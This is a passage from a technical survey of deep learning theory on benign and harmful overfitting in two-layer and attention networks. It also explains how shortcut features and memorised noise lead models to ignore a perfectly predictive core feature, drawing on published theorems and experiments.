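Here gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(marginᵢ)), which is 1/2 when example i has margin 0 and shrinks towards 0 as the network fits that example. The slope φ′(z) is q·z^(q−1) for positive z and 0 for negative z. The noise coefficient goes up if the example belongs to the filter's own class and down if it belongs to the other. The downward changes stay small because the slope is zero once the filter's response to that noise is negative.

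The update for γ is a sum over all the examples, and none of its terms is negative, so the examples never cancel each other out. About half of them affect a given filter at any one time, because a filter that responds to μ does not respond to −μ. The update for ρᵢ comes from only one example, but it is multiplied by the squared length of that example's noise vector, which may be far greater than the squared length of μ, the matching factor in the update for γ.

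### Which grows faster

A simplified calculation shows how these two effects compare. Let a be a filter's response to μ, and b its response to the noise of one example in its class. Early in training the margins are near zero, so every gᵢ is about 1/2. In one step, a and b grow by these fractions of their current size:

- a grows by (ηq/2nm) · (n/2)·‖μ‖²·a^(q−2)
- b grows by (ηq/2nm) · ‖ξ‖²·b^(q−2)

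At the start, the weights are random, so each response is proportional to the length of its vector and a/b is about the SNR. The ratio of the first rate to the second is then (n/2)·SNR²·SNR^(q−2) = (n/2)·SNR^q.

Suppose that q = 3 and the SNR is 0.1. The squared length of a noise vector is then 100 times that of μ, and the filter's response to it is initially 10 times larger. The response to one example's noise therefore grows 1,000 times as fast as the response to μ would grow from that example alone. Since half of the examples are active at a time, about 2,000 are needed for the response to μ to match that rate. With an SNR of 0.01, about 2 million are needed.

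The number of steps in the proofs depends on the same quantities. The signal coefficient reaches a substantial size after a number of steps proportional to 1/(σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q), and the noise coefficients do so after a number proportional to n/(σ₀^(q−2)·(σ√d)^q). The ratio of the second number to the first is n·SNR^q.

### Why the early leader keeps its lead

The power q makes a large response grow disproportionately fast. For two responses that start at 0.02 and 0.01 and follow the same growth law, the table gives their sizes when the larger one reaches 1.

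| Activation | Growth per step | Larger response | Smaller response |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (ordinary ReLU) | constant | 1 | 0.99 |
| q = 2 | proportional to the response | 1 | 0.50 |
| q = 3 | proportional to its square | 1 | 0.02 |

With q = 3, the larger response grows fifty-fold while the smaller one doubles. Cao and colleagues use this effect to divide training into two stages. In the first, all the gᵢ stay roughly constant, and the coefficients for either the signal or the noise grow faster. This stage ends when the faster-growing coefficients reach about 1, while the others are still near the scale of their starting values.

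In the second stage the gᵢ shrink. If the signal is ahead, all the margins rise together, because μ is present in every example. This reduces every gᵢ. Since each gᵢ multiplies the update to its example's noise coefficient, the noise coefficients stay small while the training loss falls towards zero. If the noise is ahead, the network fits each example through its own noise. This also reduces every gᵢ, and so reduces the sum that drives γ. The core feature still predicts every label, but learning it would now reduce the training loss very little.

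### Two outcomes with the same training loss

Cao and colleagues state the result as two theorems, which hold with probability at least 1 − 1/d. In both, ε is the target training loss and can be arbitrarily small.

| | n·SNR^q is large | n·SNR^q is small |
|---|---|---|
| Signal coefficient | reaches a constant size in at least one filter of each class | stays near the scale of the starting values |
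| Noise coefficients | stay near the scale of the starting values | reach a constant size |
| Training loss | at most ε | at most ε |
| Test loss | at most 6ε + exp(−n²) | a constant that does not shrink with ε |

"Large" and "small" mean above and below 1 by logarithmic factors, and the theorems do not cover the narrow band between. The training loss does not distinguish the two cases.

The paper calls the first case benign overfitting, meaning a perfect fit that leaves the test error near the best possible, and the second harmful overfitting. The name "benign overfitting" is a little misleading, because in that case the network interpolates without memorising much. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, consider wrong training labels essential for studying whether interpolation is at odds with generalisation, which is reasonable because a network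 can't fit a wrong label using the core feature. Training with correct labels is a more direct test of why a network would store noise when a perfect pattern is available, and the second theorem gives a clear example.

One weakness of the second theorem is that it concerns the test loss, not the share of wrong answers. A network that gave every new example a margin of 0.5 would have a test loss of 0.47 even though it made no mistakes.

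### Ordinary ReLU and wrong labels

In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the power activation with the ordinary ReLU, max(0, z), which is much more common in practice. They proved their result for a version of the model in which each label is wrong with a small probability p, while the core patch still follows the true label. New examples have wrong labels at the same rate, so no classifier can have a test error below p.

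The threshold now depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ⁴d:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ is at least a certain constant times σ⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d)), where C is another constant.
- If n‖μ‖⁴ is at most a smaller constant times σ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

The training loss again goes to zero on both sides. The theorem covers p = 0, where every training label is right, so a network can misclassify at least 10% of new examples even when the core feature predicts every training label.

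An example with a wrong label pushes the signal coefficient down. Such examples are hard to fit, but Kou and colleagues prove that the gᵢ of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other. An example that falls behind has a larger gᵢ, so its noise coefficients grow faster and it catches up. As long as p is small, the correctly labelled examples therefore outweigh the others and the signal coefficient keeps rising.

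The experiments testing the theory used artificial data with 20 training examples, 10% wrong labels, between 100 and 1,100 dimensions, and a core vector μ of length 1 to 11. After 100 steps the training loss was below 0.01 in every setting, but the test error varied with the dimension and the length of μ. With 100 dimensions and a μ of length 5, the test error reached the optimum of 10%. In the same setting, the largest and smallest training margins never differed by more than 6. This supports the claim that the margins stay close to each other, though a difference of 6 still allows the gᵢ to differ by a factor of about 400.

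### Why the two thresholds differ

With ordinary ReLU, the slope is 1 for any positive response, so a large response doesn't grow faster than a small one, and learning either the signal or the noise doesn't prevent the network from learning the other. Kou and colleagues show that the ratio of γ to the sum of the noise coefficients stays at roughly SNR² throughout training. Both above and below the threshold, the network learns the core feature and memorises every example's noise. The threshold determines whether the learned core feature is strong enough to outweigh the memorised noise on a new example.

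A rough calculation gives the same threshold. Once the network has fitted the training set, each noise coefficient is about 1, so γ is about n·SNR². That is the filter's response to the core patch of a new example. The stored noise is a sum of n nearly perpendicular vectors, each of length 1/(σ√d), so its total length is √n/(σ√d), and its response to fresh noise has a spread of √(n/d). Dividing the response to the core by this spread and squaring the result gives

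(n·SNR²)² / (n/d) = n·d·SNR⁴ = n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d).

The same quantity appears in the averaging example. There σ was 1 and the core strength s was ‖μ‖², so the quantity is ns²/d, which is the square of the ratio of a new example's mean margin to the margin's spread. It is 9 in the two rows of the earlier table with 99.9% test accuracy, 0.9 in the row with 83% and 0.09 in the row with 62%. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) gives a similar error bound for linear classifiers. The bound has n‖μ‖⁴ in its denominator when the core feature is weak, but it depends on ‖μ‖² instead when the feature is strong, and more examples then no longer improve it.

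With the power activation, a network needs a much stronger signal to learn the pattern. In the first row of the averaging table, with s = 30 and 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, n·SNR³ is only about 0.016. By that measure, a network with q = 3 would be well within the noise-memorising case on data where simple averaging gets 99.9% of new examples right. The comparison is only suggestive, because the theorem requires many more than 10,000 dimensions.

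The ReLU theorem also requires d to be well above n‖μ‖²/σ², or equivalently, n·SNR² to be small. The core feature then contributes little to the training margins, and the proof approximates each margin by the example's own noise coefficients. So every network the theorem covers fits its training examples mainly by memorising their noise, even when its test error is close to the best possible.

### A pattern that no linear rule can use

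In the models so far, a linear rule was enough to use the core feature. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) studies a core feature that no linear rule can use. The core patch combines two perpendicular vectors, a and b. It is a + b or −a − b for the label +1, and a − b or b − a for the label −1. The label therefore depends on whether a and b appear with the same sign, which is an "exclusive or" (XOR) problem. An input and its negative are equally likely and have the same label, so any linear rule is right exactly half the time.

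A ReLU network with fixed output weights can still learn this pattern, and whether it does again depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ⁴d. Up to constant factors, the harder pattern needs no more examples than the linear one. The proof requires the cosine of the angle between a + b and a − b to be below 1/2. When the two directions are closer together, the guarantees are weaker, and for a range of core strengths the analysis proves neither success nor failure.

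Their simulations suggest that the threshold holds beyond the conditions of the proof. They used a cosine of 0.8, outside the range of the main theorem, with 10% wrong labels and 40 filters for each class. In one set of runs they fixed n at 80 and varied the dimension d from 10 to 406, although the theorem requires d to be at least on the order of n², which is 6,400 here. When they plotted d against n‖μ‖⁴/σ⁴, settings with equal test accuracy lay along straight lines, as expected if accuracy depends only on their ratio.

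### Attention

Transformers process an input as a series of patches or tokens. An attention layer computes a weight for each token from the tokens themselves, and the weights add up to 1. In principle, the layer could give noise tokens weights near zero, which might prevent the network from memorising the noise.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, analysed one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. One token held the core feature and the rest held noise. They describe a feedback loop in which more attention to the core token helps the later weights learn the core feature, which further increases attention to that token. The same loop can operate on noise. Whether it favours the core feature or the noise depends on n·SNR², where n is the number of training examples and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. When this quantity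 is above a constant, the test loss is close to zero. When it is below one, the test loss stays at a constant level even though the training loss still vanishes.

Setting q = 2 in the formula for the power activation gives the same threshold as for the attention model, although the proof of that formula does not cover q = 2. At an SNR of 0.01, ignoring constants, the attention model needs about 10,000 examples, while the power activation with q = 3 needs about a million. Jiang and colleagues present this difference as an advantage of transformers.

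The attention model seems to need a stronger core feature than the ordinary ReLU network does. The ReLU threshold, n·d·SNR⁴, equals (n·SNR²)²·(d/n), so when d is much larger than n, it can be far above 1 while n·SNR² is far below 1. Part of this difference comes from whether the theorems measure test loss or accuracy. By the rough calculation above, the core feature adds only about n·SNR² to a new example's margin in the ReLU network too. If that is small, the test loss is high even when nearly all the answers are right.

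Magen and colleagues studied a single attention head trained with some wrong labels, and their results suggest that the measure is only part of the explanation. They proved that two steps of gradient descent, with a carefully chosen step size, can fit all the labels and bring the test error close to the rate of wrong labels, provided that the SNR is at least a constant times 1/√n, which is again a condition on n·SNR². For the max-margin solution, they proved that this condition is also necessary, and that with a weaker core feature the model fits the training set but does poorly on new data.

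Their analysis also shows that, after the two steps, the noise tokens receive at least 97% of the attention in examples with wrong labels. In correctly labelled examples, the core token gets at least an even share, provided its strength stays within a fixed bound. The model therefore relies most on noise where the core feature does not match the label, unlike the ReLU network, which memorises every example.

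Later papers reach the same threshold with fewer simplifications. In *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also train the linear layer, and they follow the test loss through three phases. When n·SNR² is small, their bound on the test loss rises in the middle phase, as the model learns noise. If there are no wrong labels, the final loss is at least 0.483. A model could have that loss and still classify every new example correctly, with a margin of 0.47 on each. The analysis is also meant to cover wrong labels, but the paper defines the data so that the core token follows the recorded label, not the true one. Taken literally, this definition would make the core feature agree with the wrong labels, so it is unclear how much the result shows about them.

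Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied adversarial training, which alters each training input in the most damaging way possible within a set distance. When the alterations are small, n·SNR² must still be above a constant. Moderate alterations keep the attention weights almost equal, so the model behaves like a linear one, and n·SNR² must then be on the order of 1/ε, where ε is the target training loss. They report that experiments on artificial data and three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, agree with the theory.

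### How far the results reach

The proofs require very high-dimensional data. For the power activation with q = 3, d must be on the order of m⁴n⁴. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n⁴ alone is about 6 × 10¹⁸, but each image has only 3,072 dimensions. The ReLU theorem needs d to be on the order of n² or more, which is still 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. The XOR simulations suggest that the thresholds can hold in far fewer dimensions, but dimension also matters outside the proofs. Noise vectors overlap more in low dimensions, and Magen and colleagues found in their experiments that benign overfitting required a large dimension. However, *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) shows that specially chosen starting weights can produce benign overfitting without a growing dimension.

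Fixing the output weights matters less, at least in some cases. Shang, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained both layers of a ReLU network in *Initialization Matters*. If the output weights start large, they hardly change, and training proceeds much as if they were fixed. When they start small, the hidden layer first grows until it reaches a certain ratio to the output layer, and then both grow together. Whether overfitting is benign depends on both the starting scale and the SNR.

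The papers on the power activation, on ordinary ReLU and on XOR all leave deep networks to future work, and the transformer results above cover only a single attention layer. The thresholds also contain constants that the proofs do not specify, so nobody can predict whether a network will memorise a real dataset by computing n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d).

The noise in these models is also simpler than real noise. It has the same distribution for every example, regardless of label, whereas background clutter probably differs between photographs of ships and photographs of cats. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) allows the noise to differ between classes. Such noise carries some information about the label, so it is no longer strictly noise, and learning it can be partly useful.

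Perhaps the largest simplification is that the core feature is one fixed vector, or a handful of them in the XOR case. With a single vector, all the examples push the weights in the same direction from the first step. But a network has to combine many pixels before the shape of a cow becomes useful. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested an extreme case, in which the label depends only on whether a hidden subset of about half the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The pattern predicts every label, but no single bit helps on its own, except with the smallest subsets.

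Paren trained small transformers and plain fully connected networks on this task and on versions with unreliable features. The transformers overfitted less and coped better with unreliable features, but they struggled to learn complex patterns even from large training sets. The fully connected networks showed the opposite tendencies and kept improving with more data.

In the two-patch model, more examples always favour the core feature. Paren, however, found that more distinct examples could make a transformer less accurate when the number of updates was fixed. The transformer's training accuracy was also low, so it had learned neither the pattern nor the noise in the time available. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the number of updates grew in proportion to the training set. The comparison between transformers and fully connected networks is harder to interpret because, at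 the same width setting, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters. They also trained with weight decay and dropout, two standard measures against overfitting that the fully connected networks did not use.

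## Why can a perfect pattern go unlearned when a shortcut covers most examples?

In the two-patch model, the network memorised noise instead of the core feature only when the core feature was weak or there were few examples. Adding a shortcut makes the same failure possible with much more data. If the background gives the right answer for nine in ten pictures of cows and camels, the network only needs to memorise noise to fit the tenth. Almost no training loss then remains, so gradient descent makes little further change to the network, and the core feature can stay unlearned.

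### Two simulations that differ only in the noise

Bayat and colleagues ran two simulations to separate the effect of the shortcut from the effect of the noise. Each input had a core feature that matched the label and a background feature, five times as large, that agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. Only one of the simulations also included noise features in the inputs. They trained a linear model on each dataset by gradient descent on the log-loss.

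In both simulations, the model learned the background first because the background's contribution to the score grows faster at the start of training. At that point all margins are zero, so every example has the same influence on the gradient. All the examples push the core weight in the same direction. Their pushes on the background weight are five times as large, but 10% of them go the wrong way, so the net push is 5 × 0.8 = 4 times the push on the core weight. The background input is also five times as large, so its contribution grows 4 × 5 = 20 times as fast as the core feature's.

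*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form. The shortcut is learned faster early in training if its strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the core feature, where α is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. The simulation meets this condition if strength is measured as squared size, since the shortcut's value is 25 × 0.8 = 20 and the core feature's is 1.

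The early growth of the background weight drives the exceptions' margins below zero. But as the ordinary examples reach large margins, their influence on the gradient fades and the exceptions come to dominate it, pushing the background weight down and the core weight up. Without noise features, only these changes could lower the exceptions' loss, and the model ended up classifying new exceptions correctly. With noise features, the model fitted the exceptions through their noise instead. Its training loss also went to zero, but it failed on new exceptions. Bayat and colleagues got the same results with two background features instead of one.

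Even without noise, the model never fully unlearns the background. In a simple case, both features have size 1 and the loss is exp(−margin), which is close to the log-loss for large margins. If a share p of the examples are ordinary and a share q are exceptions, after training for a time t the ordinary examples have margin log(1 + 2pt) and the exceptions have margin log(1 + 2qt). The core weight is half the sum of these margins, and the background weight is half their difference.

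| Training time | Core weight | Background weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 1.1 |

These figures apply when 90% of the examples are ordinary. The background weight levels off at ½·log(p/q), while the core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. Nagarajan and colleagues call the imbalance behind this effect statistical skew. Because of it, a model may still rely noticeably on a shortcut when training stops, even if endless training would make that reliance negligible.

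A shortcut can also hinder learning of the core feature when memorisation is impossible. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer ReLU network trained on fresh examples at every step, so the noise never repeated. The core feature was an XOR of two inputs, and the shortcut was a single input. They proved that if exceptions are rare enough, with a share that shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, the network gets nearly all ordinary examples right and nearly all exceptions wrong. This holds even after about as much data as the network would need to learn the XOR without the shortcut. By then, the large margins of the ordinary examples had slowed learning almost to a halt.

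When the exceptions made up a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR. It also keeps the shortcut, in a separate group of hidden units. So a shortcut alone is enough to cause a long delay, and noise can make that delay permanent. The network can use the noise to memorise the exceptions, which removes the loss that would eventually have led it to learn the core feature.

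### The price of each solution

In a linear model, the length of the weights explains why the model would end up with the noise when the core feature could also have fitted the exceptions, a question the simulations leave open. Gradient descent on the log-loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest squared length of all the weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

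Suppose a training set has 20,000 examples, of which 20 are exceptions. The core feature has size 1, the shortcut has size 10, and there are 10,000 noise inputs with variance 1. This is the data model of Puli and colleagues with more examples and more noise. A weight of 1 on the core feature alone gives every example a margin of exactly 1, and the weight vector has a squared length of 1.

The alternative is to put no weight on the core feature and 0.14 on the shortcut. The shortcut then adds 1.4 to the margin of every ordinary example and subtracts 1.4 from the margin of every exception, so each exception needs 2.4 from its noise to reach a margin of 1. A noise vector's inner product with itself is about 10,000, so the weights must include each exception's noise vector multiplied by its label and by 2.4/10,000. Each of these scaled vectors has a squared length of 2.4²/10,000, or about 0.0006.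 The 20 scaled vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is close to the sum of their squared lengths.

| Solution | Core weight, squared | Shortcut weight, squared | Noise weights, squared length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut plus noise | 0 | 0.020 | 0.012 | about 0.03 |

The ordinary examples have a margin of 1.4 instead of 1 to leave slack for the stored noise. This noise has a length of about 0.11 and typically shifts an ordinary example's margin by about that much in either direction. A slack of 0.4 covers all but about two of the 19,980 ordinary examples, and storing a trace of those two examples' own noise makes up their shortfall while adding almost nothing to the total. The exceptions also disturb one another slightly, but small changes to the 20 coefficients can correct this. These adjustments make the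 total approximate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 30 to change the outcome.

If both weight vectors are rescaled to length 1, the core feature alone gives every example a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31, while the shortcut and noise together give margins of at least 5.7 and losses below 0.004. The shortcut and noise do better even though they require memorising 20 examples and the core rule requires memorising none. Memorising 20 examples takes little weight when there are 10,000 noise inputs to do it with, and a shortcut of size 10 also needs only a small weight.

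The max-margin solution is a mixture of the two. Suppose the core feature supplies a part a of the required margin, and ignore the disturbances. The squared length is then a² + C·(1 − a)², where

C = 1/B² + 4k/d,

B is the size of the shortcut, k is the number of exceptions and d is the number of noise inputs. The length is smallest when a = C/(1 + C). In the example, C is 0.018, so a is also about 0.018, and a feature that predicts every label supplies only about 2% of the margin.

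A model with the shortcut-plus-noise weights gets nearly all new ordinary examples right but misclassifies nearly all new exceptions. If one in a thousand test examples is an exception, as in training, its test accuracy is 99.9%.

A shortcut can harm predictions even when it is no larger than the core feature, though a larger one does more harm. With B = 1, the formula gives a C just above 1, so the solution relies on the two features about equally. They cancel on a new exception, and the prediction is little better than chance.

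### What Puli and colleagues proved

Puli and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem about the max-margin solution. It applies when there are enough training examples n and four further conditions hold:

- the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples;
- d is at least a constant times k·log(3n);
- B is larger than another constant times √(d/k);
- the core feature is perfect and has size 1.

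With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut then contributes more to the score than the core feature does. New exceptions therefore have a negative average margin, so accuracy on them is below 50%.

The proof builds noise weights from the exceptions' noise vectors, as above. These weights raise each exception's margin in proportion to d, but the random disturbance to an ordinary example grows only as √d. In the example, with 20 exceptions and 10,000 noise inputs, these amounts are about 10,000 and 450 before scaling. The rest of the proof shows that the resulting classifier has a shorter weight vector than any that relies more on the core feature.

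Puli and colleagues prove as a corollary that the theorem doesn't require overparameterisation, and the worked example has about half as many weights as training examples. Plain logistic regression can therefore fail in this way even when training examples outnumber weights, the usual standard for plentiful data.

In the simulation described in the first section, the shortcut had size 10 and agreed with the label for 90% of the 1,000 training examples. After 50,000 epochs, the training loss was about one billionth. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model got about 90% of ordinary examples and about 30% of exceptions right, so its overall accuracy was below 40%.

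The simulation doesn't illustrate the theorem as cleanly as it seems to. It had about 100 exceptions and 298 noise inputs, so C is about 1.35, and by the rough formula the core feature should supply more than half the margin in the max-margin solution. The theorem's second condition would also require d to be at least a constant times 800. So the length of the weights probably doesn't fully explain this result. The model may still have been far from the max-margin solution, because the direction of the weights can keep changing long after the loss is negligible. In that case, the shortcut's head start early in training would be part of the cause.

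Bayat and colleagues state a theorem that matches their two simulations. As the training set grows and the penalty on large weights shrinks at a suitable rate, a linear model without noise features classifies new examples by the core feature alone, while one with noise features predicts the label that goes with the background for almost every new example. The result for the model with noise features requires d to be much larger than log n, and the shortcut to be large compared with σ√(d/m), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m is the number of ordinary examples.

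These conditions look too weak. The last step of the proof uses the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which needs d to grow with the number of exceptions, not just with log n. With a million examples, 100,000 exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs, d is far above log n, but the noise almost certainly can't fit all the exceptions. The result is safer to use where the conditions of both theorems hold.

### When the core feature is more than one number

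The core feature in these models is a single clean number, whereas a cow's shape is spread over thousands of pixels and varies from cow to cow. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that, as a result, the more pictures a model has to separate by shape, the larger its weights must be, because each added picture may be a hard case. If the model uses the background for the ordinary pictures, its other weights only have to handle the few exceptions and can be smaller. They call this geometric skew.

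Nagarajan and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. To each image they added one number representing a background colour. The images had enough features for a linear rule to separate the classes without the colour. But as the link between colour and class in training went from none to complete, the max-margin classifier did steadily worse on test images with the link reversed. They also proved that in simple tasks of this kind, linear models don't use the shortcut if the data have neither geometric nor statistical skew.

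Puli and colleagues object that a model can put some weight on a shortcut without harm, and they give an example in which the shortcut's weight is positive but test accuracy is still 100%. This is a fair objection to the theory, since a model gets a new exception wrong only if the shortcut outweighs the core feature. It doesn't apply to the digit experiment, where accuracy did fall.

### Bigger networks, worse results on exceptions

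If a model fits the exceptions by memorising noise, a model with more capacity to memorise should do worse on new exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on two image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell whether a person's hair is blonde. Gender is a shortcut because few of the blonde people are men. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The training loss gave extra weight to examples from small groups, so that every combination of label and shortcut counted equally.

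The CelebA models were convolutional networks with widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers trained on 1 to 10,000 random features, which were computed from the output of a fixed network.

| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, widths that fit all training examples | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
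| Waterbirds, enough features to fit all training examples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

On both datasets, average test error fell as model size increased, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models. The smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, had the highest error.

The extra weight on small groups helps to explain why the small models did well. Without it, models of all sizes did badly on the worst group. The small models could not memorise the exceptions, and mistakes on exceptions added a lot to the loss, so they could only reach a low loss by using features that worked for every group. In a model large enough to fit everything, the extra weight makes no difference in the long run, because the max-margin solution requires a margin of at least 1 on every example, whatever its weight in the loss.

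Sagawa and colleagues then reproduced the effect in simulated data, where they could change one thing at a time. They used 3,000 training examples, 90% of them ordinary, with 100 core inputs of variance 100 and 100 shortcut inputs of variance 1. The lowest worst-group test error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit the training set, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when the shortcut inputs carried no information, or when the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time. Increasing model size did harm only when the shortcut was both common and at least as informative as the core inputs.

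These results led to the hypothesis in the first section, that overparameterised models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. A rough count for the simulation is consistent with this. The average of the 100 core inputs has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so it gives the wrong label for 16% of examples. A model that relied on it would have to memorise about 480 of the 3,000 examples. The shortcut inputs identify the background almost without error, so a model that relied on them would have to memorise only the 300 exceptions.

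The theory makes the same comparison using the length of the weights. The squared length of a solution based on the shortcut can be as low as a constant plus a multiple of the number of exceptions. Any solution that ignores the shortcut has a squared length of at least a multiple of the total number of examples. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and there are enough noise inputs, the worst-group error is at least two thirds. Without noise inputs, it can be below a quarter.

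The core feature in the theory of Sagawa and colleagues is noisy, with a variance of at least 1, so the shortcut adds information about the label. Their theorem therefore does not explain why a perfect feature would go unused, and it covers a different case from the theorem of Puli and colleagues. The photographs fall somewhere in between. In CelebA, hair colour defines the label, but lighting and image quality may keep a network from reading it perfectly.

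Bayat and colleagues also found evidence that networks fit the exceptions one by one. They estimated something close to Feldman's measure of memorisation for each Waterbirds training picture, and the scores were higher for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water than for birds on their usual backgrounds. However, a high score does not prove that the network used noise.

### Is margin maximisation to blame?

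Puli and colleagues attribute this to the preference for large margins. The max-margin solution only requires each margin to be at least 1, so ordinary examples can have much larger margins than exceptions. A classifier that used only a perfect core feature of constant size would give all examples the same margin. They prove that if there are more training examples than input dimensions, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins on all training examples must put all its weight on the core feature. On this view, a loss that penalises unequal margins should stop the model from using the shortcut, and a later section covers the losses they designed to do this.

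Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that the squared loss, (1 − margin)², also produces shortcut reliance, even though it is lowest when every margin is exactly 1. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a network's outputs change during training, to analyse a linear network with unlimited data. In their setup, the inputs form clusters, and most of the data belong to clusters that share the shortcut.

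If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the trained weight in the direction of a cluster's centre has magnitude π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the variance within clusters. With v = 0.01, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.99 and one with 10% gets 0.91. With v = 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. The rare cluster's weight is therefore almost as large as the common one's when examples in the same cluster are nearly identical, but much smaller when they vary widely.

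Lim and colleagues also examined one of the losses that Puli and colleagues recommend, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared score to the log-loss. They proved that as λ grows, the decision boundary approaches that of the squared loss. This happens because a strong penalty keeps the margins close to zero, where the log-loss is nearly a straight line with slope −1/2. Adding the quadratic penalty to this line gives a squared loss with a smaller target margin, 1/(2λ) instead of 1. In a test with four clusters and a two-layer ReLU network, the boundary already matched that of the squared loss at λ = 1.

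The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about the core feature. Puli and colleagues assume it has the same strength in every example, so the core feature alone can give all examples equal margins, while Lim and colleagues assume that examples vary within each cluster. To see how much this matters, suppose the core feature always has the right sign, but its size is 0.5 in half the examples and 1.5 in the other half, like an animal that is sometimes far from the camera and sometimes close. The shortcut has size 1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. There is no noise, and the data are unlimited.

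| Loss | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Margin of an exception with a weak core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Log-loss, in the limit of long training | 2 | 0 | 1 |

(The log-loss weights are scaled so that the smallest margin is 1.)

The squared loss puts weight on the shortcut because that makes the margins more equal on average, and the model misclassifies half of the exceptions. The max-margin solution on the same data uses only the core feature. Neither loss is safer on all data, because margin maximisation leads to the shortcut when noise can fit the exceptions with only a small increase in weight norm, and the squared loss does so when the core feature varies in strength.

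Ridge regression also uses the squared loss, and adds a penalty on the length of the weights. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that reliance on the shortcut is still rising with the size of the penalty at the value that gives the lowest ordinary test loss. A somewhat weaker penalty would therefore reduce the reliance but raise the test loss, so tuning the penalty on ordinary test data does not give the model that relies least on the shortcut.

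Lim and colleagues tested their theory on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. For each dataset, they inspected the network's test predictions by hand and found a simple labelling, based partly on the shortcut, that matched them. These labels aligned better than the true labels with the directions the network learns fastest. This agrees with the theory, but the test is not very demanding, because they chose the labels to fit what the network had already learned.

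### Where networks store the exceptions

In a linear model, the memorised exceptions are spread over all the noise weights. A deep network could store them in many places. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for them in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained on Waterbirds. The paper ranks the network's channels, which are groups of weights that each compute one filtered version of the image, by how strongly the loss on a group of pictures depends on them. It then sets the top one, two or three channels to zero and measures the change in training accuracy for that group.

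| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Largest change after zeroing up to three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% | at most 2.15 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% | at most 2.15 points |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% | up to 11.96 points |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% | up to 11.96 points |

(The last column gives one maximum for the two ordinary groups together and one for the two groups of exceptions.)

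Replacing the channels with small random values had much the same effect as setting them to zero. When You and colleagues repeated the search one layer at a time, they found sensitive channels in several earlier layers as well as the last few. They conclude that a small set of channels memorises the exceptions, while the network as a whole handles the ordinary pictures.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The network had not memorised most of the landbirds on water, since it got more than half of them wrong even in training. Training accuracy exceeds test accuracy by about 12 points in both groups of exceptions, which is a rough measure of how much the network memorised. Exceptions are also likely to have small margins, because their backgrounds favour the wrong class. Almost any damage to the network could therefore change its predictions for exceptions more often than for ordinary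 pictures, whether or not the damaged channels stored anything about them.

When You and colleagues altered the channels, test accuracy on the exceptions stayed fairly stable while training accuracy fell. This is a better sign of memorisation, because both should have fallen if the channels had carried only general information about birds. But the result doesn't show whether the channels respond to pixel noise or to something recognisable in particular training pictures, such as an unusual pose.

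## What happens when the data contain real identifiers?

In the last section's simulations, a model could single out an exception only by combining many noise inputs. Many real datasets contain identifiers that are much easier to use. An advertising log identifies items, and often users, by number. A medical dataset may contain hundreds of recordings from one patient, whose voice or brain activity can identify them almost as well as a name.

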